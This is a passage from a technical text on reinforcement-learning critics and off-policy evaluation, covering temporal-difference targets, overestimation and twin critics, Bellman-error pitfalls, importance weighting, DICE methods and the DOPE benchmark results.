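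The same state can lead to different returns because disturbances and the policy's choices may be random. The prediction with the smallest squared loss is the average of those returns, which is the value $V^\pi(s)$. The observed return is therefore an unbiased but noisy target, and it is known only when the rollout ends.

For the simplified humanoid that falls with probability 0.001 per step, individual returns vary around the value of 167 with a standard deviation of about 50, because some runs end almost at once and others last thousands of steps.

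### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning needs only one step of experience at a time. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the target for $V(s)$ is $r+\gamma V(s')$. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one sampled step in place of the integrals and the critic's current estimate in place of the true value.

A two-step chain shows how value spreads. The system moves from state 1 to state 2 with reward 0, then from state 2 to the end with reward 1. With a discount of 0.9, the true values of the two states are 0.9 and 1. A table with one entry per state stands in for the network. Both entries start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves an entry halfway to its target.

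On the first pass, the target for state 1 is $0+0.9\times0=0$, so its entry stays at 0. The target for state 2 is 1 because the episode ends after it, and its entry rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the target for state 1 is $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, so its entry rises to 0.225. The entry for state 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The table compares these numbers with regression on the observed returns, which are 0.9 from state 1 and 1 from state 2.

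| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.9 | 1 |
| Temporal difference, pass 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Temporal difference, pass 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Observed returns, pass 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Observed returns, pass 2 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

The reward affects the value estimate for state 1 only on the second pass. In a longer chain updated in the same order, its effect moves back one state per pass, so a reward 200 steps ahead takes about 200 passes to affect the first state's estimate. Updating the states in reverse order would take only one pass.

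A network also spreads value sideways, because a change to its weights alters the predictions for similar states. Raising the estimate for $s$ usually raises the estimate for $s'$ too, which moves the target while the critic is still approaching it. To keep the target steadier, engineers compute it with a target network, a second copy of the critic whose weights $\bar w$ change slowly. For a critic that takes both state and action, the loss is

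$$L_{\text{TD}}(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_w(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_{\bar w}(s'_i,a'_i),$$

where the policy under evaluation supplies the next action $a'_i$. The optimiser treats $y_i$ as a constant. After each update the target network moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic:

$$\bar w\leftarrow\tau w+(1-\tau)\bar w.$$

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) used $\tau=0.005$ for TD3 in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. At that rate, half of any change in the critic's weights reaches the target network after about 140 updates. The steadier target slows learning. In the two-step chain, for example, the value estimate for state 1 would stay at 0 if the target were frozen through both passes.

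### The trade of bias against variance

If the critic for the simplified humanoid is already close to the true value of 167, the temporal-difference target is about 167 on 999 steps out of 1,000 and 1 on the step when the body falls. The target's standard deviation is about 5, a tenth of the observed return's, so averaging out the noise takes roughly 1/90 as many independent samples.

Errors in the critic's estimates bias the target. If the critic is 20 points too high in every standing state, the target is 19.9 points too high, and collecting more samples of the same target does not reduce the error. The error shrinks only as new rounds of targets bring in more real rewards. Each round removes 0.6% of it, so halving the error takes about 115 rounds.

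Many implementations use a target in between, which sums the observed rewards over the next $n$ steps and uses the critic's prediction only for what follows. A common variant blends the targets for all values of $n$, using a parameter $\lambda$ to set the weights. The result is the one-step target at $\lambda=0$ and the observed return at $\lambda=1$.

### Divergence

Bootstrapping can also make a critic's estimates grow without limit when it is combined with function approximation and off-policy data, meaning data from a policy other than the one under evaluation. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls this combination the "deadly triad", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) takes its title from that phrase.

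Even a critic with a single weight $w$ can diverge. Suppose it predicts $w$ in state 1 and $2w$ in state 2, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the target for the step from state 1 to state 2 is $0.9\times2w=1.8w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update on this step changes the weight to $w+0.1\,(1.8w-w)=1.08w$. If the data contain only this step, the weight grows tenfold in 30 updates.

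The policy's own rollouts would continue from state 2 to the end, where the target is 0. The update for that second step multiplies the weight by 0.6, so the two updates together shrink it by about a third. Data from another policy may contain the correcting step too rarely, or not at all.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says such divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective, but that one-step temporal-difference learning with a linear approximator converges when trained on the policy's own data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 1995 counterexample by Leemon Baird in which the estimates diverge in a small problem with a linear approximator. Divergence therefore does not require a large network. Evaluating a fixed policy on its own rollouts removes one of the three ingredients, but the convergence guarantee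 for linear approximators does not extend to neural networks.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested target networks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates settled to similar values with or without a slowly updated target network, although they fluctuated more without one. When the policy also learned from the critic, quickly updated targets led to highly divergent value estimates.

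### Overestimation and the twin-critic remedy

A policy trained to maximize a noisy critic's estimates tends to choose actions whose values the critic overestimates. If ten actions are all worth 100 and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 115, even though each estimate is unbiased. Temporal-difference learning then uses this overestimate in the target for the preceding state.

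A policy with continuous actions cannot compare every action to find the one the critic values most, but it follows the critic's gradient upward with respect to the action, which has a similar effect. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a small enough policy update leads to overestimation on average, provided that the critic does not underestimate the actions the policy would choose if it were updated with the true values. They also showed that errors accumulate, because if each Bellman update leaves a residual error $\delta$, the critic estimates the discounted sum of $r-\delta$ instead of $r$. A constant residual of $-1$ at a discount of 0.99 therefore inflates the value by 100.

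To measure the effect, they trained DDPG, an earlier actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return of 1,000 rollouts of the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the return on both tasks.

Their remedy trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

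$$y=r+\gamma\min\big(Q_{\bar w_1}(s',a'),\,Q_{\bar w_2}(s',a')\big).$$

In the example with ten actions, suppose the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate from critic 1. If critic 2's errors are independent of critic 1's, its estimate for that action averages 100, and the lower of the two estimates averages 99.5. Real twin critics share training data and targets, so their errors are partly correlated and the correction is less exact.

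The effect of taking the minimum varied widely by task. Without it, TD3's average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper. The return rose slightly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 9,533 to 9,793.

When a policy is not being optimised against the critic, taking the minimum of the two estimates biases the result downward. If the action is fixed in advance, both estimates average 100, but the lower one averages 94.4. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) identified this underestimation in TD3 and set out to correct it. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) splits the error of an ensemble of critics into random noise and systematic bias. Averaging more critics reduces the noise but leaves any bias they share.

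Recent measurements show both overestimation and underestimation. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) compared DDPG's estimates for the start of a run with returns averaged over 25 trajectories, and again found noticeable overestimation on most tasks. After an initial phase, a conservative variant's estimates were mostly below the returns.

Twin-critic algorithms now tend to underestimate returns. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze policies after a million training steps and compared their critics' estimates with Monte Carlo returns. The critics of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that also takes the minimum of two critics, underestimated returns by 55 points on HalfCheetah and 14 on Walker2d. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement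 Learning* (2026) tracked the gap between estimate and return over two million steps on six tasks. ALH, one of the algorithms it tested, underestimated markedly compared with TD3 on Hopper and BipedalWalker.

### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Since the true value is rarely known, engineers may look for a check that needs no reference rollouts. An obvious candidate is the Bellman error, the amount by which the critic violates the Bellman equation. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compared it with the value error $\Delta=Q-Q^\pi$, which is what an evaluator cares about. The two are related by

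$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

If the critic is wrong by a similar amount in successive states, those errors nearly cancel in the Bellman error. For example, a humanoid that never falls and receives a reward of 1 per step has a value of 200 at $\gamma=0.995$. A critic that outputs 180 in every state is wrong by 20, but its Bellman error is only $180-(1+0.995\times180)=-0.1$. Errors that flip sign at random from state to state do not cancel this way. At a discount of 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

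The check is even weaker when data are missing. Suppose every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is 0. The discount is 0.9, and the data contain only one step, from state 1 to state 2. A critic that outputs 90 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 is wrong about both states, but it satisfies the equation exactly on this step because $90=0.9\times100$.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics for fixed expert policies on five simulated robots, using a million recorded steps per dataset in the on-policy comparison. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, adjusting the predictions on both sides of the Bellman equation. The other, fitted Q evaluation, held the target side fixed during each update, as a target network does. To make the noisy datasets, they ran the expert policy, replaced some of its actions with random ones and added Gaussian noise to the rest. The noise level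 in the table sets both the share of random actions and the size of the Gaussian noise. The table shows results for the humanoid and gives value error as a share of the average true value.

| Noise in the data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct minimisation | 1.11 | 6% |
| None | Fixed targets | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | Direct minimisation | 0.53 | 69% |
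| 0.1 | Fixed targets | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.5 | Direct minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| 0.5 | Fixed targets | 483.69 | 10% |

With noisy data, the method with a far smaller Bellman error estimated values much less accurately. Direct minimisation can lower the Bellman error by adjusting predictions for next states and actions that can't be checked against the data. Fixed targets prevent this, but their accuracy then depends on how well the network generalises to those next actions.

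The Bellman error is still somewhat useful when the data come from the policy itself. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same method on such data. They also proved that the value error at a state equals the average signed Bellman error over the states the policy will visit, weighted by the discount and divided by $1-\gamma$. Small errors with the same sign add up in that average, but squaring the errors before averaging discards their signs.

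### Accuracy while the policy is changing

For fixed targets on noise-free data, errors ranged from under 1% to 11% of the average true value across the five robots, which is among the better results for critics. However, the policy was frozen, and a million steps is equivalent to a thousand runs of 1,000 steps. A critic's task is harder inside a training loop, because the policy changes while the critic is still learning its value.

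Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, examined such critics in PPO and TRPO, two algorithms that collect new rollouts with the current policy. In these experiments, they collected 2,048 steps per iteration. On Walker2d, the critics fitted their training targets well, even on state-action pairs held out from training, but their predictions differed from the returns for those held-out pairs by about 50%.

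The targets help explain how both results can hold. Ilyas and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$, so a real reward 50 steps ahead entered the target with only 8% of its discounted weight. The critic's own earlier predictions supplied most of the information about the distant future. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later experiment with language models. A critic trained with $\lambda=0.99$ soon explained nearly all the variance of its targets, but this did not imply that it predicted the observed outcome accurately. The paper recommends fixing this by training the critic on the final outcome.

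Insufficient training of the critic is another cause. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argued in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the true value often rises faster during training than the critic can follow. In chaotic systems such as walking robots, changing the policy's weights by $\Delta\theta$ can change the return by an amount proportional to $\|\Delta\theta\|^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below one. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a weight change 100 times smaller makes the change in return only ten times smaller.

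On Hopper, when each PPO update used the whole batch of data, the critic got few updates per iteration, its value errors were large, and PPO failed to find a good policy. Smaller batches gave more updates, more accurate values and better policies. Wang and colleagues then took the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which normally updates its critic once per iteration, and changed only the number of critic updates. With more updates, it matched or beat PPO on the standard benchmarks they tested. The 50% error reported in 2018 therefore depends heavily on the targets and the amount of training.

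### Critics that predict the whole distribution of returns

An ordinary critic outputs the mean return, which says nothing about how returns vary from run to run. A distributional critic estimates the random return $Z(s,a)$ itself, using a version of the Bellman equation in which both sides have the same distribution:

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}r+\gamma Z(s',a').$$

A common design outputs a set of quantiles of the return. The estimate for the 10% quantile, for example, should exceed the actual return in 10% of runs. During training, the loss penalises this estimate nine times as heavily for being too high as for being too low by the same amount, so the expected loss is lowest at the correct quantile.

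A critic that predicts quantiles of the return can miss rare failures if it has too few quantiles. Policy A in the earlier table earned 980 points in a normal run and 490 in the 1% of runs that ended in a fall. The lowest of 25 evenly spaced quantiles is at the 2% level, so even with perfect training, all 25 would be 980 and the critic's output would not show the falls. Critics that predict failure directly avoid this problem.

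Training algorithms often use the distribution to control overestimation instead. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) describes one such method, truncated quantile critics, which pools the quantiles of several critics and discards the highest before forming the target. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when its algorithm kept those high quantiles. The truncation makes training more stable, but the critic no longer estimates the actual distribution of returns.

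*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* measures errors in the mean of the predicted return distribution separately from errors in its shape. On HalfCheetah, its default critic predicted returns 88 points too low on average, with a spread 1.36 times the real one. The critic's 80% interval contained 1% of the real returns, but 92% once both distributions were shifted to the same mean, so the predicted spread was roughly usable. The paper attributes the bias in the mean to taking the minimum of two critics when computing the targets.

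### Critics that take the policy as an input

Each critic discussed so far evaluates only one policy, so a new policy requires new training. A policy-conditioned critic also takes a description of the policy as input, so it can score policies whose runs were not in its training data.

Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, used the policy's weights $\theta$ as its description. They defined three value functions: $V(\theta)$ for the average return over starting states, $V(s,\theta)$ for the return from a given state, and $Q(s,a,\theta)$ for the return after a given first action. To train $V(\theta)$, the algorithm runs a policy for one episode, stores its weights with the return, perturbs the weights and repeats. It fits $V(\theta)$ to the stored pairs by regression, as with an ordinary critic, except that each data point is a whole policy.

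In one test, they trained a critic for 100 episodes on Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that propels itself through a fluid. They then froze the critic and created five policies with random weights, which they improved only by following the critic's gradient with respect to $\theta$, without running the policies. These policies earned 297 on average, while the best policy in the training data had earned 225. In a second test, a critic $V(s,\theta)$ learned from a fixed set of 100,000 steps in which the best policy scored 58. New policies trained with this critic reached 237, but the score fell to 167 as the critic's training continued.

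The Swimmer policies were linear and had few weights. For deeper networks, Faccio and colleagues obtained similar results only in the simplest environments. Even a modest humanoid policy, with 67 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 21 outputs, has 9,877 weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the weights without changing the policy's behaviour, so the critic must also learn that many different orderings of the weights describe the same policy.

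Policy fingerprinting describes a policy by its behaviour instead of its weights. The critic feeds the policy a set of probe states, which are learned along with the critic's other parameters, and uses the resulting actions to represent the policy. Because the method does not depend on how the policy's weights are arranged, *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) could apply it to larger networks and to architectures absent from the training data.

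A policy-conditioned critic is still accurate only for policies similar to those it was trained on. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) defines the training goal as a low average error over a chosen distribution of policies and states. This average can be low even when the error is large for a policy that the distribution rarely produces, such as one trained by a new algorithm.

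Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics Are Essential for Actor-Critic*, give a condition under which data from one policy suffice to evaluate another. They assume that the value is a linear function of known features of the policy, state and action, and that the Bellman equation approximately preserves this form. After $T$ refreshes of the target network, the expected squared error is at most of order

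$$\gamma^{T}+C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}^2)+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the sampling error, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the error of the linear form, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the features that matter for the new policy. Unlike earlier guarantees, the theorem does not require the data to contain every action that the new policy might take. It does not cover the neural networks in the paper's experiments.

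In those experiments, Bai and colleagues trained ten critics with ten policies on two simulated tasks, without the twin-critic minimum. Averaged over four random seeds, their method performed better than tuned versions of SAC and TD3. They cite a 2023 thesis by Griesbach, which found that none of the major earlier variants of policy-conditioned critics were competitive with standard algorithms. All these comparisons measure the return of the trained policies. An engineer screening candidate policies needs a different test, such as the rank correlation between predicted and true returns on policies that the critic was not trained on.

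### Why a useful critic can be a poor measure

Improving a policy requires only that the critic rank actions correctly within each state. If a critic overestimates every action in a state by the same amount $c(s)$, its slope with respect to the action does not change:

$$\nabla_a\big[Q(s,a)+c(s)\big]=\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The policy therefore improves exactly as it would with the correct values, however large $c(s)$ may be.

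PPO and TRPO tolerate even more error. They subtract the critic's prediction for a state from the return that followed, and the difference shows whether an action was better than expected. Subtracting any function of the state leaves the average policy gradient unchanged and affects only its noise. The critics studied by Ilyas and colleagues could therefore be off by 50% and still help a great deal, as policies trained without a critic earned just over a tenth as much reward. A more accurate value function, fitted to five million state-action pairs, reduced the noise much further.

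Offsets in critics' estimates matter when an engineer compares policies, because each policy usually has its own critic. Policies A and B had average returns of 975 and 950. If A's critic is 40 points too low and B's is 10 points too low, the estimates are 935 and 940, and B wrongly ranks above A, even though each critic may have worked well for its own policy.

Conversely, removing bias does not guarantee a better policy. Roditis and colleagues' method showed almost no overestimation on any of their four robots, but it had the highest return on only two. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that either overestimation or underestimation can help training, depending on the environment. An algorithm tuned for the best policy may therefore use a deliberately biased critic.

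Some critics also estimate something other than the task's return. SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour to its critic's targets, so even a perfect SAC critic includes that bonus in its estimates. Discounting changes the estimate too, by giving later rewards less weight, as with the humanoid whose late falls barely changed its value.

For evaluation, it is safer to freeze the policy and train a new critic on the policy's rollouts, without the minimum or the bonus. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used this approach to compare two ways of training critics, and found that adding rollouts from a learned model made the critics more accurate. For the reference values, it ran 2,048 rollouts from each of 256 state-action pairs, or 524,288 rollouts per environment, whereas the policies had trained on only 100,000 steps.

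A less demanding check compares the critic's average prediction over the starting states with the average discounted return of rollouts kept out of training. For the simplified humanoid, 100 such rollouts estimate the average return to within about 5 points, which is enough to detect an offset of 40 in the critic's predictions but not one of 2. The check does not measure the critic's errors in individual states.

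## Estimating performance from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's average return from data that other policies gathered, so the new policy never has to run. Engineers use it when a bad run could break a robot or hurt someone, or when there are too many candidates to test. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues trained policies from logged data and found that returns varied widely between training algorithms and tasks (*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2021). This variation makes it hard to choose an algorithm, or one of the dozens of versions saved during training, without a way to score them.

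The log is a list of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It may come from an older controller, a human operator or another policy's training run. Some logs also include the probability density of each action under the logging policy, but many do not, for instance when the old controller mixed a network with hand-written rules. The engineer can safely compute the new policy's action in any logged state, but that action usually differs from the logged one, so the log does not contain its outcome.

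### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation trains a critic on the log by repeated regression. It begins with a critic $Q_0$ that outputs zero everywhere. For each logged step $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s'_i)$, the program computes the action $a'_i$ that the new policy would take in the next state $s'_i$, and forms the target $r_i+\gamma Q_0(s'_i,a'_i)$. It then fits a new critic $Q_1$ to these targets, recomputes the targets with $Q_1$, fits $Q_2$, and so on:

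$$Q_k=\arg\min_Q\sum_i\Big(Q(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a'_i)\Big)^2,\qquad a'_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'_i).$$

After the last round, the estimate is the average of $Q_K(s_0,a_0)$ over starting states, with the new policy choosing $a_0$. The method does not use the logging policy's probabilities.

Each round extends the critic's horizon by one step. The humanoid that never falls has a true value of 200 at $\gamma=0.995$, and a perfectly fitted critic outputs 127 after 200 rounds and 199 after 1,000. Most implementations replace the separate rounds with a slowly changing target network, as in temporal-difference learning.

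*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loop to estimate the whole distribution of returns. The network takes a quantile level between 0 and 1 as an extra input, so it can output any quantile. It can output the 0.5% quantile, for example, and so show policy A's falls, which happen in 1% of runs and which a critic with 25 fixed quantiles could not show. The accuracy of that estimate still depends on how many falls the log contains. Kuang and colleagues prove that estimating the whole distribution takes no more data than standard methods require for the mean, though their theory assumes a finite set of actions.

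### Actions that the log does not contain

The regression fits the critic at logged actions, but the targets use the critic's output at the new policy's actions. If those actions are far from the logged ones, the targets depend on extrapolation.

Suppose the logged knee commands in some state lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and the value rises steadily over this range from 94 to 106. The new policy commands 0.8. A critic that extrapolates this line outputs 116, but the command actually makes the leg overshoot and the robot fall, so the true value is 40. The log has no steps in this state with commands near 0.8, so further training on it does not correct the estimate. The error enters the target for the preceding state and spreads back to the start of the run over later rounds.

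More data from the same logging policy helps little, because the new steps cover the same narrow range. In the tests by Fujimoto and colleagues described earlier, fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the humanoid policy's true value. But the data came from that same policy with noise added to its actions, so the log contained many actions close to the policy's own.

### Why importance weights explode

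Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by reweighting the returns in the log. Let $\beta$ be the logging policy and $\pi$ the new one. The probability density of a whole run is a product of the starting density, the action densities and the transition densities. The dynamics are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, which leaves

$$W_T=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

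The average of $W_T$ times the return over logged runs is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, provided that $\beta$ can produce every action that $\pi$ can. Computing this estimate does not require a model of the robot.

The trouble is the variance. Suppose that both policies add Gaussian noise of the same size to each command, and that their means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations. Let $z$ be the logged command's distance from the logging policy's mean, in standard deviations. For one command, the ratio of the densities is

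$$w=\frac{e^{-(z-\delta)^2/2}}{e^{-z^2/2}}=e^{\delta z-\delta^2/2}.$$

In the log, $z$ is a standard normal variable, for which $\mathbb{E}[e^{cz}]=e^{c^2/2}$. The mean weight is therefore 1, and the mean squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{-\delta^2}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{2\delta z}]=e^{-\delta^2}e^{2\delta^2}=e^{\delta^2}.$$

The second moment multiplies across independent commands and successive steps, so for $d$ commands and $T$ steps it is $e^{d\delta^2T}$. With $\delta=0.1$ and six commands, it is $e^{0.06T}$, which is about 400 at 100 steps and $10^{26}$ at 1,000 steps.

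Dividing the number of logged runs by the second moment of the weights roughly gives the equivalent number of runs of the new policy. At 100 steps, 1,000 logged runs are equivalent to two or three. At 1,000 steps, a typical weight is $e^{-30}$, or about $10^{-13}$, although the mean is 1. Half of that mean comes from runs that occur about once in 200 trillion. A real log contains none of them, so if the rewards are positive, the estimate is almost always far too low.

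Engineers commonly weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own time step, since later actions cannot affect it. They also commonly divide by the sum of the weights, which lowers variance but adds some bias. Neither change removes the exponential growth. A reward 200 steps into the run still has a weight with a second moment of about 160,000, and at $\gamma=0.995$ that reward counts more than a third as much as an immediate one.

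A deterministic policy has no density, so Fu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to such policies. If the logging policy has the same mean and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second moment of the importance weight after a single step is about 7 for one command and 127,000 for six.

When the log lacks action densities, the engineer must estimate them by fitting another network to the logged actions, and this network's errors also multiply over the run. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true densities and obtained more accurate importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates than Fu and colleagues had with estimated ones.

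### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a critic's estimate and uses importance weights only to correct the critic's errors. With $\hat V(s)$ as the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions, the estimate from one logged run is

$$\hat V(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,W_{t+1}\Big(r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Here $W_{t+1}$ is the product of the ratios up to and including step $t$, and $\hat V$ is zero once the run has ended. If the critic is correct, the bracket averages zero, so the weights do not bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, the sum cancels the critic's error on average, however large it is. The estimator is therefore unbiased if either the critic or the weights are correct, which is why it is called doubly robust.

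The weights multiply the critic's one-step errors instead of the full rewards. If those errors are a tenth the size of the rewards, the variance falls by a factor of about 100. This reduction is useful at 100 steps, where the weights' second moment is 400, but makes no practical difference at 1,000 steps, where it is $10^{26}$. The guarantee does not apply when the critic is poor and the action densities are estimated, because both parts are then wrong.

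### Density ratios and the DICE family

Two policies can produce very different sequences of actions and still visit much the same states. Density-ratio methods use this by giving each logged step a single weight,

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}.$$

The numerator of $w(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends at a state and action, and the denominator is the density of that state-action pair in the log. The average return is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[w(s,a)\,r]/(1-\gamma)$. In the Gaussian example, if the small offset in the commands did not change which states the robot visits, the second moment of $w$ would be $e^{0.06}\approx1.06$ for a run of any length.

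Nobody can observe $d^\pi$ without running the policy, so the methods use a balance condition. The time spent at a state must equal the share of runs that start there plus the discounted flow from other states. For every test function $f$, the correct weights therefore satisfy

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[w(s,a)\big(\gamma f(s',a')-f(s,a)\big)\Big]=0,$$

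where the new policy chooses $a_0$ and $a'$. The DICE family of estimators trains two networks against each other on this expression. One represents $f$ and tries to make the left side large, with a limit on its size. The other represents $w$ and tries to bring the left side back to zero. The solution is a saddle point, a minimum for one network and a maximum for the other. Such training can circle around the solution or stop early, and the log offers no direct check on the result.

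van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, replace the contest with repeated fitting, much as fitted Q evaluation does for values. Each round updates the current weights by adding the share of starting states to the discounted flow that those weights imply.

### Rollouts in a learned model

A third group of methods trains a network on the logged data to predict the next state and reward, then uses the network to simulate the new policy. The models covered here predict low-dimensional states, such as joint angles and speeds, but models that generate video raise further problems. One trained model can evaluate any number of policies.

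The model's outputs become its own inputs, so errors compound. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of 0.001 and that the dynamics amplify existing errors by 1% per step. The total error is 0.17 after 100 steps and over 2,000 after 1,000, by which point the simulation no longer predicts the real robot's motion. Errors accumulate much less when the dynamics damp them, as in a stable gait. The policy may also steer the model into states that the log doesn't cover, where the predictions are extrapolations.

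*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) reduces how often the model has to predict from its own output. It uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until the result resembles the training data. Given the current state, the model generates a short segment of states and actions at once. The last state of each segment becomes the starting state of the next, until the run is complete. A separate network predicts the rewards. With eight-step segments, which worked best, a run of 768 steps takes 96 predictions instead of 768.

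Left alone, the model would imitate the logging policy. To imitate the new one, the program shifts the segment $\tau$ at each denoising stage in the direction

$$g(\tau)=\alpha\,\nabla_\tau\sum_u\log\pi(a_u\mid s_u)-\lambda\,\nabla_\tau\sum_u\log\beta(a_u\mid s_u).$$

With $\alpha=\lambda=1$, this is the gradient of the logarithm of the importance weight. The method uses the same ratio as importance sampling, but it guides the model as it generates runs instead of reweighting finished ones. An earlier method, policy-guided diffusion, omitted the second term and generated whole runs at once. In a toy problem where the two policies moved in different directions, its runs stayed too close to the logged ones. At full strength, the second term can make the model generate physically impossible motion, so Goli and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ smaller than $\alpha$, which introduces some bias.

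They also bound the mean squared error. If the ratio $\pi/\beta$ never exceeds $\kappa$, the bound contains powers of $\kappa^w$, where $w$ is the segment length, which improves on the $\kappa^T$ typical of methods that treat a whole run at once. The condition is demanding, though, and in the Gaussian example the ratio has no upper limit. If the commands stay within three standard deviations of the logging policy's mean, $\kappa$ is about 5.9 and $\kappa^8$ is about 1.4 million, so the bound is informative only if the diffusion model reproduces the logged segments almost perfectly.

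### The DOPE benchmark

Fu and colleagues built the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark (DOPE) to compare these methods on the same tasks. Each task comes with logged data, 10 to 96 policies to evaluate, and reference values from at least 1,000 real rollouts per policy. The discount factor is 0.995.

The tasks form two groups, RL Unplugged and D4RL. RL Unplugged has nine tasks, ranging from swinging up a pole on a cart to making the 21-joint humanoid run. Its logs come from training runs that included both successes and failures, and the policies to evaluate were trained on those logs, so they tend to resemble the data. D4RL includes simulated walkers, mazes and a robot hand. Each walking robot has five logs, which came from random, medium or expert policies or from mixtures. The policies to evaluate come from separate training runs and may behave quite differently from the logs.

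The table gives rank correlations from 2021. The variational power method is another density-ratio estimator. Fu and colleagues did not report results for learned models on D4RL.

| Method | RL Unplugged, median | Humanoid run | D4RL, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Fitted Q, squared loss | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Fitted Q, distributional | 0.69 | 0.74 | |
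| Learned model, feed-forward | 0.64 | 0.35 | |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Variational power method | 0.01 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| DICE | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

On RL Unplugged, learned models and fitted Q evaluation ranked policies fairly well, but methods based only on weights did no better than chance. The autoregressive model, which predicts state variables one at a time so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones, was the best overall. It failed on a task in which a robot arm inserts a ball, with a correlation of −0.33, because it gave all the policies similar values. Distributional fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated poor policies on the tasks where it did badly.

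Importance sampling had the lowest median on these tasks, but at 0.91 it was among the best methods on the humanoid. This is surprising because, with 21 joints, its weights should have been useless after a few steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights may help because it leaves an average over the few logged runs most like the new policy, and that average can rank policies even when it is far from their true values. Fitted Q evaluation with a squared loss did so badly that even the best of its five top-ranked policies was almost as poor as the worst candidate. The doubly robust estimator used the same kind of critic and so ranked the policies the same way.

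No method ranked policies reliably on D4RL. Fu and colleagues say that, in their experience, all methods work better when the logging policy is a noisy version of the policy being evaluated, which was not the case in either group.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

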